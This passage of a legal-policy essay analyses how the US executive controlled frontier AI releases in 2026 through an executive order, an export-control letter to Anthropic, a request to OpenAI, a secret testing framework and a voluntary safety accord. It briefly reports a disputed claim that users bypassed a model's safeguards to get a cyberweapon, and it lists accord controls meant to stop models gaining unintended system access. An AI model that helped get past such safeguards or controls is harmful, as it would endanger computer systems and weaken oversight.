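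Complying with a modest order is cheaper than challenging it in court. Filing the reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, for example, would have cost a developer much less than a federal lawsuit. A company that sued would also draw attention to whatever it did not want to report, and would still need the department's goodwill to get export licences.

Courts can also be too slow. Anthropic got its first injunction in 17 days but waited 171 days for Lin's final ruling and 200 for the D.C. Circuit's. A 60-day testing hold would end long before either ruling. Judges can hear a dispute that has expired if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for review, but a developer whose model is already on sale has little reason to continue the case.

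An informal threat may leave nothing to challenge in court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials violate the First Amendment if they coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. Anthropic could prove a threat because Hegseth made it in front of the company's executives and then publicly carried out part of it. A developer that changes its release date after a private phone call from an official has much less evidence.

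## Control over model releases in 2026 without a statutory mandate

In June 2026, the Trump administration's actions led Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to delay another, although no statute requires a company to get federal permission before releasing a model. Only the action against Anthropic relied on a legal power.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal force on developers |
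|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signed an order calling for voluntary reviews before release | None |
| June 12 | Commerce required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Binding, if the export-control statute covers such access |
| June 25–26 | White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | Ended Anthropic's duty |
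| July 8 | Officials reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | None |
| August 3 | The White House announced that it had finished its review framework | None |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies signed a safety accord | None |

### Executive Order 14409

The June 2 order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no statute as its basis for reviewing models. It does not need one, because it gives instructions only to federal officials. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to do two things:

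- set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" for early access.

The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. If the partners then had exclusive access for three weeks, the public would get the model 51 days after the government did. That is close to the 60 days in the sample testing order, but a developer could decline to take part.

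Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore use the export-control statute ten days later without violating the order, and Anthropic could not sue to enforce the clause. The Center for American Progress calls the two actions a "stark contradiction", which is a fair description of the policy but not of the law.

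The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not qualify on that basis. The Congressional Research Service says there could also be gaps if major developers decline to participate or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

### The mandatory draft

Officials had disagreed for weeks about whether to make the review compulsory. In early May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that new models should reach the public only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Mitchell (2026) reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* that the White House had several drafts at the time, and that some officials wanted to make pre-release review a condition of government contracts. The White House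 chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then wrote that the administration would not pick winners and losers, apparently to play down the drug comparison.

An early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The review was already voluntary in the draft that President Trump unexpectedly declined to sign in May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* shows that this draft gave the government 90 days and contained the same licensing clause. A source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, got the period cut to 30 days while others still wanted a mandate.

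Hassett compared the review to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. The agency can keep a new drug off the market because Congress made its approval a legal requirement. Congress has passed no such law for AI models, so the mandatory version of the review lacked that statutory basis. Making review a condition of government contracts would have been easier to defend in court.

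### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said that using such a letter was not new, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

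The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities, all of them already known and ones that other public models could also find. Commerce's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation.

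The letter barred access by foreign nationals but not by Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Suppose Fable had 100 million users, 40 million of them were foreign nationals, and an identity check caught 99% of the foreign nationals. The other 400,000 could still have used it, and each one's access might have counted as an unlicensed export. A willful violation of the export-control statute can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than a violation of the DPA. Few companies would take that risk, so the restriction on foreign nationals in effect recalled the models in the US too.

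On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable remained restricted until June 30, when he withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

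Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) states that non-US organizations still faced restrictions on Mythos after that date. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for both models, so if restrictions continued, they were no longer based on the June 12 letter.

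### What the export-control statute covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government a clearer basis for this kind of order than the DPA does. Congress passed it so that Commerce could forbid unlicensed transfers of goods, software and technology to foreigners. Under the DPA, government lawyers would have to read a power to forbid into a word such as "allocate". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", in contrast to the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

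The government would still have to show that the statute covers what the letter controlled. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case for export controls. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic a copy of the weights could therefore require a licence. But the weights stay on the company's servers and ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would not have affected public access. It would also have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

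Model outputs are harder to classify. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, so an answer containing the design of a controlled hacking tool might qualify. The letter instead named the two models and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any item that they were necessary to develop or use.

The government's case is weakest on access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. A 2016 rule added that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of the model.

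Commerce could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive because the regulations depend on what the recipient gets, not on what a determined recipient could work out from it.

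Commerce told companies for years that export controls don't cover remote use. That advice could also hurt it in court, because under *Loper Bright* a long-held agency view carries more weight than a new one. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which is consistent with the earlier advice because it would extend export controls to remote use.

The two provisions that Lutnick cited raise further problems. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does not explain a ban on access by a Canadian lawyer. The other, section 4817(b)(1), is not limited to particular countries. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but it applies to technologies identified through an interagency process with public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler testified that the June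 letter had no interagency review and did not require one. Unless an earlier process had already covered models like these, a challenger could argue that Commerce had skipped a condition Congress set.

Even on a generous reading, the statute covers only part of what the sample orders demand. It concerns transfers to foreigners, so it could not stop an American company from training a model with American staff or selling it to verified Americans. It also gives Commerce no general power to require developers to run tests. It is more useful for a secrecy order, because posting weights online makes them available abroad. However, the regulations exempt published software, and requiring a licence to publish would raise free-speech objections. The Harvard essay suggests that the exemption might have protected Fable too. That is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because a company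 that never gives users its software has not really published it.

The sanctions law at issue in the tariff ruling would not have been a safer choice, because it bars the president from restricting "informational materials".

### OpenAI's limited preview

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government influenced a release without citing any law. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

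OpenAI complied on June 26. It gave the government the names of customers and received feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks. It objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default" because that would keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. OpenAI assessed that the model did not reach the company's internal threshold for critical cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

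Sam Altman was blunter on social media, calling the limited launch "bad news". On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. Officials had not finished writing the government's framework by then, so they could hardly have followed it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but would not publish it, although the June order classified only the benchmark. An official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The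 framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

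The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap for a security policy, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but cannot recall downloaded weights. The exclusion does avoid the hardest free-speech dispute, which would be over a ban on publishing weights.

The White House can keep the framework secret partly because it is voluntary. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally cannot enforce an unpublished rule against a company that had no actual notice of it. But secrecy may make the framework less effective. Industry sources told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026) that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

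### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It considers this functionally equivalent to licensing and sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Some critics on the right agree. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

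Kessler's testimony in July was stronger evidence of a threat than anything in June. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order. Anthropic has even less freedom to refuse, because Commerce lifted its controls after the company promised to cooperate on future models, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose those controls.

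Not all of the companies' consent was a response to threats, however. On May 5, more than a month before the letter to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center evaluate their models before release. Ball and Frazier, who oppose compulsion, had also recommended a voluntary testing window. A developer may want the government to find a dangerous flaw before a criminal does, and may prefer a short delay to a new statute.

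Defenders of the administration can also argue that if users could turn Fable into a cyberweapon, the government had to act before Congress could write a licensing law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

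If the government was right about the flaw, the need for speed is a reasonable defense of a temporary restriction in June. That argument is weak for the framework, which officials had two months to write and then kept secret. By August they could have published the criteria and a procedure for objections without revealing the classified benchmark.

Calling the system licensing fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI submitted its plans, waited, and launched broadly after officials approved. Legally, though, OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on June 26 without breaking any known order. The government's leverage depends on the export-control statute, which has its own weaknesses. Better identity checks would reduce that leverage, because a developer that could reliably verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans after receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

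For developers, the informal system is in some ways worse than licensing. The Atomic Energy Act gives an applicant published criteria, a hearing and access to the courts, and OpenAI had none of these. A secret process would also make favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the public has no list of trusted partners to check.

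### Whether a threatened company could sue

A request is hard to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, because a company can sue only over a final action with legal consequences. The government would argue that OpenAI was free to refuse. OpenAI had little reason to sue, since a lawsuit would almost certainly have lasted longer than the 12-day delay.

When officials use threats to suppress speech, courts can find coercion even if compliance is nominally voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state said the distributors could ignore the notices, but the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an informal system of censorship. The 2024 *Vullo* ruling on coercion follows the same reasoning.

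A developer could cite Kessler's public testimony as evidence that officials had tied the voluntary path to a penalty. It would also have to show that releasing a model is protected speech, which is unsettled. If it couldn't show that, it could argue that the officials had exceeded their statutory powers, but a judge might conclude that asking was not an exercise of power.

The letter to Anthropic is easier to challenge because it imposed a legal duty. Anthropic did not sue over it, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the letter's directive (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argues that the directive exceeds the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Like anyone challenging an action under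 the export-control statute, Legion cannot rely on the Administrative Procedure Act.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The government made that argument in an earlier dispute over files for 3-D-printed guns, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), when it stopped controlling the files under the rules at issue and then asked the judge to dismiss the challenge as moot.

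Legion has a good reply in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), where the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the no-fly list after the government had removed his name, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't relist him for the same reasons. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. The court hearing Legion's suit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

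A customer who objected to OpenAI's delay would have a harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users over officials' pressure on the platforms, because the users had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them. OpenAI's statement that it limited the preview at the government's request would help a customer show causation, but the customer would still need a legal right to a product that OpenAI had not yet put on sale.

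### The accord and the task force

In the autumn the administration moved toward what the president called corporate "self-policing". On September 29 Trump and executives from six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control in the one-page document:

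- monitoring during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and controls to stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix them if they do not;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the internal team's and the auditor's reports.

These safety measures are more specific than anything in the June order, and they apply during training as well as before release. But the accord is voluntary and gives the government no power to order an audit, see the results or stop a model that fails one. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

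The accord also creates an antitrust risk for its signatories, because they are rivals who promised to meet regularly to set standards. Section 708 of the DPA provides an antitrust defense only for agreements made under its required procedure, and a White House signing ceremony does not satisfy that requirement.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

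A presidential announcement cannot give the force the power to make rules for companies, so its leaders can use only the powers their own agencies already have. For example, the FTC could sue a company that falsely advertised that it followed the accord, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. But the FTC could not use that law against a company that openly withdrew from the accord and released its next model without an audit.
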